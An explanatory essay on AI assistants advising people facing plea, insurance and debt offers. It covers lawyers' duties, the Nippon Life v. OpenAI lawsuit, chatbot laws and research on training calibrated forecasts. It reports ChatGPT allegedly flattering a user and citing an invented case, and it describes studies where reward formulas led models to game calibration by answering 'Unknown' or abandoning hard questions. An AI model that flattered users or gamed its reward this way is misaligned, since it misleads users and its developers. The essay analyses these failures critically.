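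There is some evidence that flattery makes people more willing to seek an AI's advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study of 1,364 people, reports that users of a flattering AI were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Users of a neutral AI favored friends and family by a wider margin. The difference arose mainly because the flattering AI made people feel understood. For a defendant, the risk is that an agreeable chatbot replaces a call to a lawyer who might disagree.

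Payment by an interested party doesn't always corrupt advice. In the United States, the government prosecutes criminal defendants and also pays the lawyers of about four in five of them, but those lawyers take instructions from their clients, not from prosecutors. A payer can weaken advice by underfunding it, though. Wilford and colleagues cite a 2017 report that Louisiana had about 363 public defenders and needed over 1,700 more. Similarly, a county that bought an AI assistant for people in its jail could let an independent defence organisation write the assistant's instructions, but pay only for a model too weak to read the evidence file.

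Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on product recommendations in all 12 models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A policyholder could similarly ask an insurer's assistant for a table comparing accepting with appealing. But a table won't include facts the assistant leaves out, and nobody seems to have tested the method on legal offers.

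An assistant supplied by an institution should not recommend accepting or refusing that institution's offer. The drawback is that an insurer's assistant may have more information than any independent one, including which document the reviewer was missing. It can share that fact without making a recommendation. If a patient asks whether to accept a denial, the assistant should say that it works for the insurer, name the missing document, give the appeal deadline and explain how to find independent help.

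## Rules that bind human advisers and AI systems

A lawyer who advised a defendant on a plea offer while secretly taking instructions from the prosecutor could lose her licence. AI assistants aren't licensed, and the professional rules for lawyers don't apply to them. Those rules are still a useful standard, because courts and bar associations have spent decades working out what a person facing an offer needs from an adviser.

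### What a lawyer owes a client with an offer

Most American states base their rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) writes. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority*, which closely follows the ABA's version, requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decision on whether to settle. In a criminal case, the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

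Minnesota's Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to explain enough for clients to make informed decisions. The D.C. Bar's version also requires lawyers to promptly tell clients the substance of any settlement offer or proposed plea bargain.

Rule 2.1 requires lawyers to exercise independent judgement and give candid advice. The official comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.1 Advisor* entitles clients to the lawyer's "honest assessment", including facts they may not want to face. Lawyers may deliver bad news gently, as long as they stay honest. They may also raise matters outside the law, such as how a conviction would affect the client's job.

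Candour seems to require more than a neutral list of pros and cons. Yet 15% of the defence attorneys surveyed by Wilford and colleagues refused to recommend a decision on a plea. Those attorneys could argue that a lawyer can be frank about the odds and still leave the decision to the client.

### Three Supreme Court decisions on plea advice

The Sixth Amendment, which guarantees criminal defendants the help of a lawyer, also sets a minimum standard for that help. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a defendant who blames their lawyer for a bad result must show that the lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and that there is a reasonable probability that competent work would have changed the result. The Supreme Court later applied this test to plea advice in three cases.

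In *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a lawyer must tell a client whether a guilty plea carries a risk of deportation. The advice must be correct if the law is clear, but if it is unclear, the lawyer need only warn that there may be a risk. José Padilla had lived legally in the United States for more than 40 years when he pleaded guilty to a marijuana charge. He said his lawyer had told him not to worry about deportation because he had been in the country so long, but the conviction made deportation almost certain.

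An assistant that only compared 18 months in prison with 48 would fall below this standard if the user was not a citizen. The assistant could ask about citizenship, but a defendant may not want to answer in a conversation that prosecutors could obtain, as they did in *Heppner*. Giving every defendant the warning without asking is safer.

In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), prosecutors had offered Galin Frye two deals over a charge of driving with a revoked licence. In one, they would have recommended 90 days in jail if he pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. His lawyer didn't tell him about the offers, they expired, and Frye later pleaded guilty without a deal and received three years. The Court held that defence lawyers must pass on formal offers with terms that may favour the client. To win, a defendant must also show a reasonable probability that he would have accepted the offer and that neither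 the prosecutor nor the judge would have blocked it.

In *Lafler v. Cooper* (2012), the defendant heard about the offer but got bad advice. Anthony Cooper had shot a woman, and prosecutors offered a sentence of 51 to 85 months. He refused, reportedly because his lawyer said prosecutors could not prove intent to murder when the wounds were below the waist. A jury convicted him, and he received 185 to 360 months. Based on the minimum terms alone, refusing made sense on average only if the chance of conviction was below 51/185, or about 28%.

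The Court held that bad advice to refuse a plea offer can violate the Constitution even if the trial that follows is fair. It ordered the state to offer Cooper the deal again and left the trial judge to decide what to do about the convictions. Both sides had agreed that the lawyer's advice was deficient, so the Court didn't have to decide how wrong a forecast must be to count as deficient. It noted, however, that a mistaken prediction about a trial isn't necessarily deficient. That is sensible, because a single verdict can't show whether a 45% forecast was right. The lawyer's reported reasoning was easier to fault, because someone who shoots a person below the waist can still intend to kill.

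These decisions would not help a defendant who refused an offer because of a chatbot's bad advice, because the Sixth Amendment guarantees help from a lawyer, not software. Defendants who choose to represent themselves can't later complain that their own defence was incompetent. The decisions also don't cover insurance and debt disputes, where people generally have no right to a lawyer.

### Which duties an assistant could meet

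An assistant can meet several of these duties. It can leave the decision to the user, explain the offer in plain language as often as the user needs, and list consequences of a conviction that a hurried lawyer might forget. It can also be candid, but developers can't assume it will be, because many models tend to agree with their users.

Other duties require investigation. A lawyer can interview a witness who changed her story, demand the evidence file and phone the prosecutor to ask whether the offer will stay open. An assistant that has only the user's account can suggest these steps but usually can't take them. The Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) points out that candid advice becomes much more complicated when a client has diminished capacity, for example because of dementia. A lawyer may notice that a client can't follow the conversation, but an assistant in a text chat might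 see no sign of it.

A lawyer owes the client loyalty and confidentiality, and usually has to decline a case if they have a serious conflict of interest. An AI assistant's loyalty depends on the company behind it. A user can't tell whether the assistant has hidden instructions from an insurer, and the assistant can't promise that its developer will keep the conversation secret from a court.

It is also unclear when an AI assistant's duties would begin. According to the American Bar Association's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*, most duties to a client start only after the client has asked for legal services and the lawyer has agreed to provide them. No lawyer has agreed to provide services when a defendant asks a chatbot a question.

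Finally, a client can report a lawyer to a disciplinary body or sue for malpractice. Few clients sue over settlement advice and few of those win, so this protection is weaker than it might seem. But even a small risk of losing a licence gives a lawyer a personal reason to be careful that an AI model lacks.

### When an estimate becomes legal advice

American states also restrict who may give legal advice. Their unauthorised-practice rules let people represent themselves but generally bar anyone without a law licence from practising law for others. The states weren't always so strict, and in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, according to Kalish. Illinois already restricted legal practice by then, and its supreme court said in 1841 that the restriction protected clients from the ignorance of "pretenders".

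Illinois defines the practice of law broadly enough to include "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law, according to court decisions that Nippon Life (2026) cites in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawyers commonly distinguish between general information, which anyone may give, and advice that applies the law to a particular person's facts. The table applies this distinction to the plea example, but courts have not yet settled how it applies to chatbots.

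| What the assistant tells the defendant | What it relies on | Likely to count as legal advice? |
|---|---|---|
| About 88 of every 100 federal defendants who went to trial last year were convicted | Published statistics | No |
| If a conviction would mean 48 months, the 18-month offer breaks even at a 37.5% chance of conviction | Arithmetic on figures the user supplied | Probably not |
| Your chance of conviction is about 45% | A judgement about the user's own evidence | Quite possibly |
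| You should take the offer | The same judgement and a view of the user's interests | Yes |

An assistant that kept to the safest statement could do harm. A defendant who took 88% as her own chance of conviction would expect to serve about 42 months after a trial, so she would accept an offer of 40 months. At her true chance of 45%, her expected sentence is 21.6 months.

A New York case tested whether the First Amendment protects individual legal advice. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train people without law licences to help borrowers fill in a one-page form to answer debt suits. In 2022, a federal judge barred the state from enforcing its unauthorised-practice rules against the programme. An appeals court overturned that order in 2025 and told the judge to apply a test that is easier for the state to pass. Developers therefore can't count on the First Amendment to protect a chatbot that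 gives similar help, especially since Upsolve's advisers were trained people doing one narrow task.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Nippon Life's lawsuit is among the first over whether a chatbot's developer can break these rules. Nippon filed it in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026. Its account of ChatGPT's part in the dispute is an allegation that no court has tested.

Graciela Dela Torre worked for the logistics company Nippon Express USA, which had disability cover for its employees from Nippon Life. In 2019, she claimed for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and the insurer approved the claim. It stopped paying in November 2021 because it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued, then settled in January 2024. She gave up all claims under the policy in return for a payment, and the court dismissed the suit "with prejudice", meaning she couldn't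 bring it again.

A year later, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might rest on errors and missing documents and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied on January 7, 2025 that there had been no errors and the case could not be reopened. According to Nippon, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly agreed, saying he had invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility. Nippon summarises this exchange without quoting it. Dela Torre then fired her lawyers.

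If Nippon's summary is accurate, ChatGPT's answer was the opposite of candid advice. Her lawyer had told her an unpleasant fact, and ChatGPT criticised how he said it without checking whether he was right.

Nippon alleges that ChatGPT then drafted Dela Torre's motion to reopen the case, which argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she learned some of the terms only later. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Nippon counts 30 further filings in that case, including 21 motions and a subpoena. Dela Torre had also sued two other companies, and she added Nippon to that suit in March 2025. Nippon lists 57 different filings there and attributes them all to ChatGPT.

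One of those filings cited a 2013 federal decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, which Nippon says does not exist. ChatGPT summarized the case when Nippon asked about it. The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a case with that name in 2011, also about arbitration, so a user who searched only for the name might have thought the citation was valid.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, of helping her abuse the court process and of practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

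OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in its motion that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, as RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports. OpenAI said that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was up to the judge in her case to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

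Nippon replied that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. It argued that the way OpenAI trained ChatGPT showed an intention to interfere, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. It also gave the court a report in which OpenAI described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal during a hacking incident. Nippon said this contradicts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a system that only predicts words. OpenAI answered that persistence is not the same as intent, which depends on whether the AI desired the result.

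Kalish thinks a human friend who gave the same help would clearly have broken the law. But Nippon sued under the statute for unlicensed individuals, and a 1917 Illinois law that bars corporations from providing legal services seems to fit OpenAI better. If the court accepts that ChatGPT is not a person, it could reject the claim for that reason alone, without deciding whether a developer may offer such advice.

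The claim that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement looks weaker. By Nippon's own account, she told her lawyer on January 3 that she wanted to reopen the case, four days before she asked ChatGPT about his reply. Nippon could answer that she might have dropped the idea if ChatGPT had told her the lawyer was right.

The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish's article appeared. Unauthorised-practice rules exist mainly to protect people who receive bad advice, but here an insurer is using them against a tool that helped its opponent. Under Illinois's broad definition, an order against OpenAI could also stop ChatGPT from helping people with much better claims than Dela Torre's, such as a patient with a sound appeal.

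### What AI companies require of their models

While the courts decide, AI companies are largely writing their own rules. AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* quotes OpenAI's usage policies, which bar people from using its products for tailored legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Nippon says OpenAI added this only on October 29, 2025, and treats the delay as evidence of complicity. The change was probably smaller than Nippon suggests. Earlier policies already barred developers who built on OpenAI's models from offering such advice without a qualified professional's review, and OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. The policy restricts users but doesn't stop the model from answering, so it does little to protect a defendant who asks about a plea offer.

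In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told its models to provide helpful information on legal, medical and financial questions without giving regulated advice or setting out a definitive course of action. They should not flatter users, or steer them by hiding facts or emphasising them selectively. They should express uncertainty in ordinary language when it ought to affect what the user does, and put a number on their confidence only if asked. A model that applied this default to legal forecasts might tell a defendant only that conviction is "a real possibility", which is too vague to compare with a break-even probability.

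In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic encourages more direct advice. It wants Claude to be frank, tailor its help to the person's situation and avoid defensive caution. Claude should be calibrated and open about how confident it is, and should respect people's right to make their own decisions. It may appeal to someone's emotions only when doing so is accurate and relevant. For example, Claude could point out that a four-year sentence would separate a defendant from his daughter, but it shouldn't mention her to frighten him into a quick decision.

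The constitution also limits what businesses can do with Claude. An insurer that built an assistant on Claude could stop it from discussing appeals, but Claude should still tell patients that it can't help with an appeal, so they can look for help elsewhere. The insurer could not make Claude manipulate patients with false urgency.

The Model Spec nearly matches a lawyer's duty to explain but not the duty to give an honest assessment, because an assessment of one person's case may be regulated advice. Anthropic's document is closer to both duties. Neither document requires the undivided loyalty a lawyer owes a client, since both companies let business customers restrict how much help a user gets. Users also can't enforce these documents as a client can enforce a lawyer's duties, and the companies can rewrite them at any time.

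A model may fail to follow its developer's published guidelines. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often gave in to one-sided arguments, which is hard to reconcile with being calibrated. Publishing guidelines can also create a legal risk for the developer. In its lawsuit, Nippon cites the Model Spec as evidence that OpenAI controls what ChatGPT does, and a developer worried about similar lawsuits might prefer to publish less.

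### New laws on chatbots

State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Legislators were mainly concerned with children and users in crisis, but bans on misrepresenting licensed professional services are also common. The laws cover different products, so a general assistant could be covered in one state but not in another.

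A New York bill would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Regulators can already act against some false claims under general consumer law. In early 2025, the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", to pay $193,000.

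Rules against posing as a lawyer are easy to justify because nobody benefits from the pretence. But an AI assistant can easily comply with them without giving better advice. It could truthfully say that it is not a lawyer and then tell a defendant with a 90% chance of conviction that the chance is 37%.

So (2026) reports in *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* that Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 and that California's Senate Bill 903 would require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated mental health advice. If a state applied the same requirement to legal advice, a defendant without a lawyer would have to find one to approve an AI assistant's estimate before receiving it.

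Part of the case for such restrictions is that AI advice can harm people other than the user. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns that AI can produce documents that look sophisticated but contain serious errors, and that companies will have to defend themselves against more baseless lawsuits. The harm to users can be worse, since a defendant misled about a plea may spend extra years in prison. Developers also earn money from advice without the duties and personal risks that lawyers must accept to be allowed to give it.

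But many of the people affected can't get a lawyer's advice. Roth and Wexler report that overloaded public defenders in San Francisco recently risked jail for contempt of court rather than take more cases, as defenders in Wyoming and New Mexico have also done. In debt suits, a ban on individual estimates would leave most borrowers guessing at their odds, while creditors would still have lawyers to advise them.

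But access to an assistant helps people only if its advice is good. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, AI drafting had not visibly improved results in court.

Since 2020, Utah's supreme court has let approved businesses that are not law firms offer legal services if they report data on harm to customers. A state could similarly let an assistant give individual estimates if its developer published how often those estimates proved right and accepted liability for plain errors, such as an invented case or a wrong filing deadline. That seems better than a ban, because it would keep help available to people without lawyers and produce evidence about its quality. Liability alone would not be enough, because a court can identify a wrong deadline from one conversation but would need the results of hundreds of cases to tell whether an assistant's forecasts are too optimistic.

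## Training a model to give this advice

One verdict can't show whether a 45% forecast was right, but a developer can score thousands of forecasts against what happened. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The score can then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

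### Two scores that reward honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a defendant's chance of conviction is 45%. A forecaster who reports 45% scores 0.55² = 0.3025 if the jury convicts and 0.45² = 0.2025 if it acquits, for an expected score of 0.45 × 0.3025 + 0.55 × 0.2025 = 0.2475. A forecaster who reports 70% has an expected score of 0.45 × 0.09 + 0.55 × 0.49 = 0.31.

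If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is zero only if *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating by 25 points raises the expected loss by 0.25² = 0.0625, from 0.2475 to 0.31.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but many natural-looking scores are not. The table gives the expected loss under three scores when the true chance is 45%.

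| Reported chance of conviction | Brier | Log | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.450 | infinite | 0.450 |
| 45% | 0.2475 | 0.688 | 0.495 |
| 70% | 0.310 | 0.823 | 0.520 |
| 99% | 0.539 | 2.537 | 0.549 |

A developer who simply measured the distance between forecast and outcome would reward a model for telling this defendant that conviction was impossible.

Proper scores also reward a forecaster for telling cases apart. In the earlier example, half of the defendants faced strong cases (a 70% chance of conviction) and half faced weak ones (20%). A model that forecasts 45% for everyone is calibrated and has an average Brier loss of 0.2475. A model that forecasts 70% for the strong cases and 20% for the weak ones has an average loss of 0.185. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between each group's forecasts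 and what happened. Both models would have a calibration error of zero, so a low calibration error alone is weak evidence that a model's forecasts are useful.

### Why grading answers right or wrong breeds overconfidence

Developers often train and compare models on questions with known answers, giving one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that guessing then never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Suppose a borrower asks how long she has to answer a debt suit, and the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. The guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, even though a wrong deadline could make her lose the case.

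On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of those answers wrong. It still answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues suggest including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of three points and 90% for nine. At both penalties, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Newer models have replaced all four.

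Forecasts of verdicts have the same problem. A model rewarded only for naming the right verdict would answer "acquittal" when the chance of conviction was 45%. It would get no extra reward for adding that conviction was nearly as likely, and no penalty for sounding certain.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which bases the reward on the model's stated confidence as well as its answer. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain that answer is and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on the confidence.

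A correct answer given with 90% confidence therefore earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence earns −0.81. If the model's answer has a 45% chance of being right, claiming 90% confidence earns zero on average, while claiming 45% earns about 0.20.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, so it can't do better by giving answers it knows are wrong and reporting zero confidence in them. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals the true chance *p* that the answer is right. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*.

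The proof fails if the log score replaces the Brier score, because the log score's loss has no upper limit. At a 45% chance of being right, an honest answer would earn 0.45 − 0.688 = −0.238 on average, which is less than the 0 that a deliberately nonsensical answer given with zero confidence would earn.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on two kinds of question. The first kind was 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of these, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs that contained the facts, so the model had to notice when it lacked evidence. The missing paragraphs are a reasonable stand-in for letters from the other side that a user leaves out. The second kind was 15,000 maths problems. The table shows the calibration error on the kind of question used in training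 and on other kinds.

| Training | HotpotQA | Other questions | Maths | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Training for calibration barely reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained on correctness alone. Training also improved calibration much more than instructions did. Telling the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

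The results on other questions matter most for legal advice, because a developer can't train on every kind of dispute. On those questions, the models' stated confidence still missed the actual success rate by 21 to 25 percentage points on average. In the plea example, an error of 8 points would move the estimate from 45% to 37%, just below the break-even probability of 37.5%. The confidences RLCR models assigned to contradictory answers also sometimes added up to more than 100%, which is like giving conviction and acquittal a 60% chance each.

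### Rewards a model can exploit

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to give wrong answers when the reward allows it. They trained three small models under up to 13 reward formulas. When the reward was a Brier or log score with nothing added for a correct answer, the most thoroughly tested model ended up with almost no correct answers. Near the end of training, it might answer "Unknown" with zero confidence.

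Partial versions of this were harder to spot. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, a model trained only for correctness got 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones right. Adding the log score to the reward cut these figures to 20% and 2%. Using a double-weight Brier penalty instead cut them to 53% and 10%, and that model had stopped giving real answers mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong anyway. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected reward for an honest answer under the double penalty is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%.

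The standard RLCR formula still worked, with results of 63% and 20%. So the weight on the Brier penalty should not exceed the reward for a correct answer. An assistant that learned to give up on hard questions would seem modest but would fail the users with the most difficult cases.

Tan and colleagues also designed formulas that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the expected direction. Using such a formula to make an assistant cautious about the chance of acquittal could push defendants towards pleading guilty, because understating that chance means overstating the chance of conviction.

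Another weakness is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels the model tries. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before calibration training, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Training with RLCR mostly moved one model's stated confidence between a few high values. When that model went from an easier maths test to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

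Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. For each question, they collect 50 answers and calculate the share that were right. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between that share and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If 40% were right, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%, so the average is still 40%. They then train on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. This improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. Similar training could help with disputes, where an assistant must be as ready to report 30% as 90%.

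*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that looks useful for disputes with more than two outcomes. The model lists several possible answers in one reply, each with its own probability, and the reward averages the Brier loss over the list. When only one answer can be right, the format stops the probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. An assistant could list conviction on the main charge, conviction on a lesser one and acquittal. On a medical test where several diagnoses could be correct, the model found more of them than one trained to give a single answer with a confidence, but its first choice was right less often (43% of the time, compared with 55%).

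### Confidence in an answer and the chance of an event

All of these methods train a model to judge whether its answer to a settled question is right. A debt suit has one correct filing deadline, and a model that is 45% sure of it could look it up and become certain. A 45% chance of conviction is different, because part of the uncertainty would remain even if the model read the whole file. Assistants also need to word these two kinds of uncertainty differently. "I'm 90% confident that you'd be convicted" could mean that the chance of conviction is 90%, or that the model is fairly sure conviction is the more likely result.

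When a model forecasts an event it can't influence, it can't fail on purpose, so the developer can train it with the Brier or log score alone. But cases that look identical can end differently, and a common training algorithm handles this badly.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides that difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division makes forecasts overconfident. In a simulation with 20 types of question, each with its own true probability, forecasts went to 1% whenever the true probability was below 50% and to 99% whenever it was above.

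Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's forecasts are close to that. Under the log score, raising a forecast by one percentage point gains 0.014 if the event happens and loses 0.034 if it doesn't. Over many cases these balance, since 0.7 × 0.014 and 0.3 × 0.034 are both about 0.01. Dividing by the spread of rewards makes the gain and the loss about the same size. Training then pushes the forecast up in seven cases out of ten and down in three, so it keeps rising.

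Removing the division fixed the problem. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to predict the results of real gene experiments had a calibration error of 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. The outcome the model rated likelier occurred about as often in both versions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Training on real outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each of 10,000 questions, they picked a random date before the question was due to close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reported one probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score once the outcome was known. They used each question only once, in chronological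 order, because a model trained on the same question again could memorise the result. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

| Forecaster on 1,265 later questions | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

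The trained model made better forecasts than o1, a leading model when OpenAI released it, but people betting their own money in a market did much better than either. Ordinary plea and debt cases have no betting market, so nobody can check an assistant's forecast against market odds.

Both versions of the training also caused problems. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme, but some answers drifted into Chinese or gibberish. The training needed added penalties for nonsense and for missing explanations.

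Later work found the same main result. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the log score on 5,120 news questions. Its Brier loss on 293 separate questions written by people fell from 0.247 to 0.179, which was lower than the loss of a model seven times its size. Most of the questions resolved within days or weeks.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a small model trained on about 2,100 questions narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier loss of 0.254 against 0.256. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. The trained model's advantage was concentrated in questions with market probabilities between 30% and 70%. This is encouraging because people often most need a good forecast for disputes in that range, but there were only 104 such questions.

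### Why disputes are harder to learn from

A lawsuit can take years to reach a verdict, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system for delayed results that stores each forecast and fills in the reward when the event resolves. The system generates about 2,000 new questions a day, so some results are always arriving. A legal version could start with disputes that end quickly, such as internal insurance appeals, and with intermediate steps in longer cases, such as whether a judge will admit a witness's identification of the defendant. Calibration on those steps wouldn't guarantee calibration on verdicts, but the developer could check it within months.

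The alternative is to train on old cases, but the model may already have been trained on their outcomes. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a model's initial training text may include resolved questions. Court files also contain documents written after the decision. In their forecasting study, Turtel and colleagues used only events that resolved after the model's training data ended, hid everything published after the forecast date, and used a separate model to determine the outcomes from later news. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a stricter rule for its market questions, keeping only those that resolve after training, so that a model that searches the web can't find the answer.

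Choosing only finished cases causes a less obvious leak. If a developer collects lawsuits filed last year that have already ended, most will be quick dismissals, defaults and early settlements, and the model would learn that new suits usually end that way. The Polymarket study avoided the equivalent problem by testing its model only on questions originally scheduled to close by the time the researchers built the dataset. For lawsuits, the developer could take every case filed in one month several years ago and follow each one to its end.

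Settled cases pose a deeper problem because they never show what a trial would have decided. Among the federal defendants described earlier, 88% of those who stood trial were convicted, but counting guilty pleas as convictions raises the figure to 99.7%. A model trained on the higher figure would tell almost every defendant that conviction at trial was certain. More defendants would then plead guilty, and their pleas would become training data for the next model.

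Training only on tried cases avoids that error, but tried cases are an unrepresentative sample. A developer can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of case that rarely reach trial. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented disputes, courts tried 40% of the close cases and 5% of the others. Counting each close trial as 2.5 cases and each other trial as 20 raises the plaintiffs' win rate from 57% to 66%, the same rate as if every dispute were tried.

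Weighting works only if the records show which cases were close. It can't correct for settlements made for a reason nobody wrote down, such as a witness who seemed shifty in a private meeting. It also magnifies the chance error in small samples. In that example, the estimate for weak cases depends on one win in ten trials.

Settled cases have no verdicts, but a developer could ask experienced lawyers to estimate how they would have gone at trial and train the model on those estimates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a similar approach, training small models to match Polymarket's prices instead of outcomes. Their forecasts improved considerably, then levelled off at about the same point regardless of model size. A model trained on lawyers' estimates would also copy their errors, such as overconfidence about strong cases. It would be safer to correct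 the estimates first, using cases that have both a lawyer's estimate and a verdict.

Past outcomes can also reflect bias. Suppose courts convict 45% of white defendants and 55% of Black defendants on the same evidence. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reproducing that gap. If the offer were 24 months instead of 18, the break-even probability would be 50%, so the model's estimates would favour trial for white defendants and the plea for Black defendants.

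Training the model to report 45% to both defendants would hide the higher risk from the Black defendant, who would refuse the offer and face an expected sentence of 26.4 months. Reporting 55% to him is accurate, but it leads more Black defendants to plead guilty. It could also lead the model to apply a group's average to a case where the judge and prosecutor behave differently. The accurate figure seems the better choice for an adviser whose duty is to the person asking, provided the developer has good evidence that the gap is real in that court and the assistant explains it. The defendant's lawyer may be able to challenge the cause of the gap.

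### The behaviour around the number

Developers can train an assistant to be less sensitive to framing without knowing any verdicts, so they can use settled cases too. They can write each question twice, once with the chance of conviction and once with the chance of acquittal, and penalise any difference between the answers. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, treats calibration as a related problem because a model's stated confidence describes its own behaviour. Unlike the other kinds of consistency the paper discusses, calibration needs an outside source of truth.

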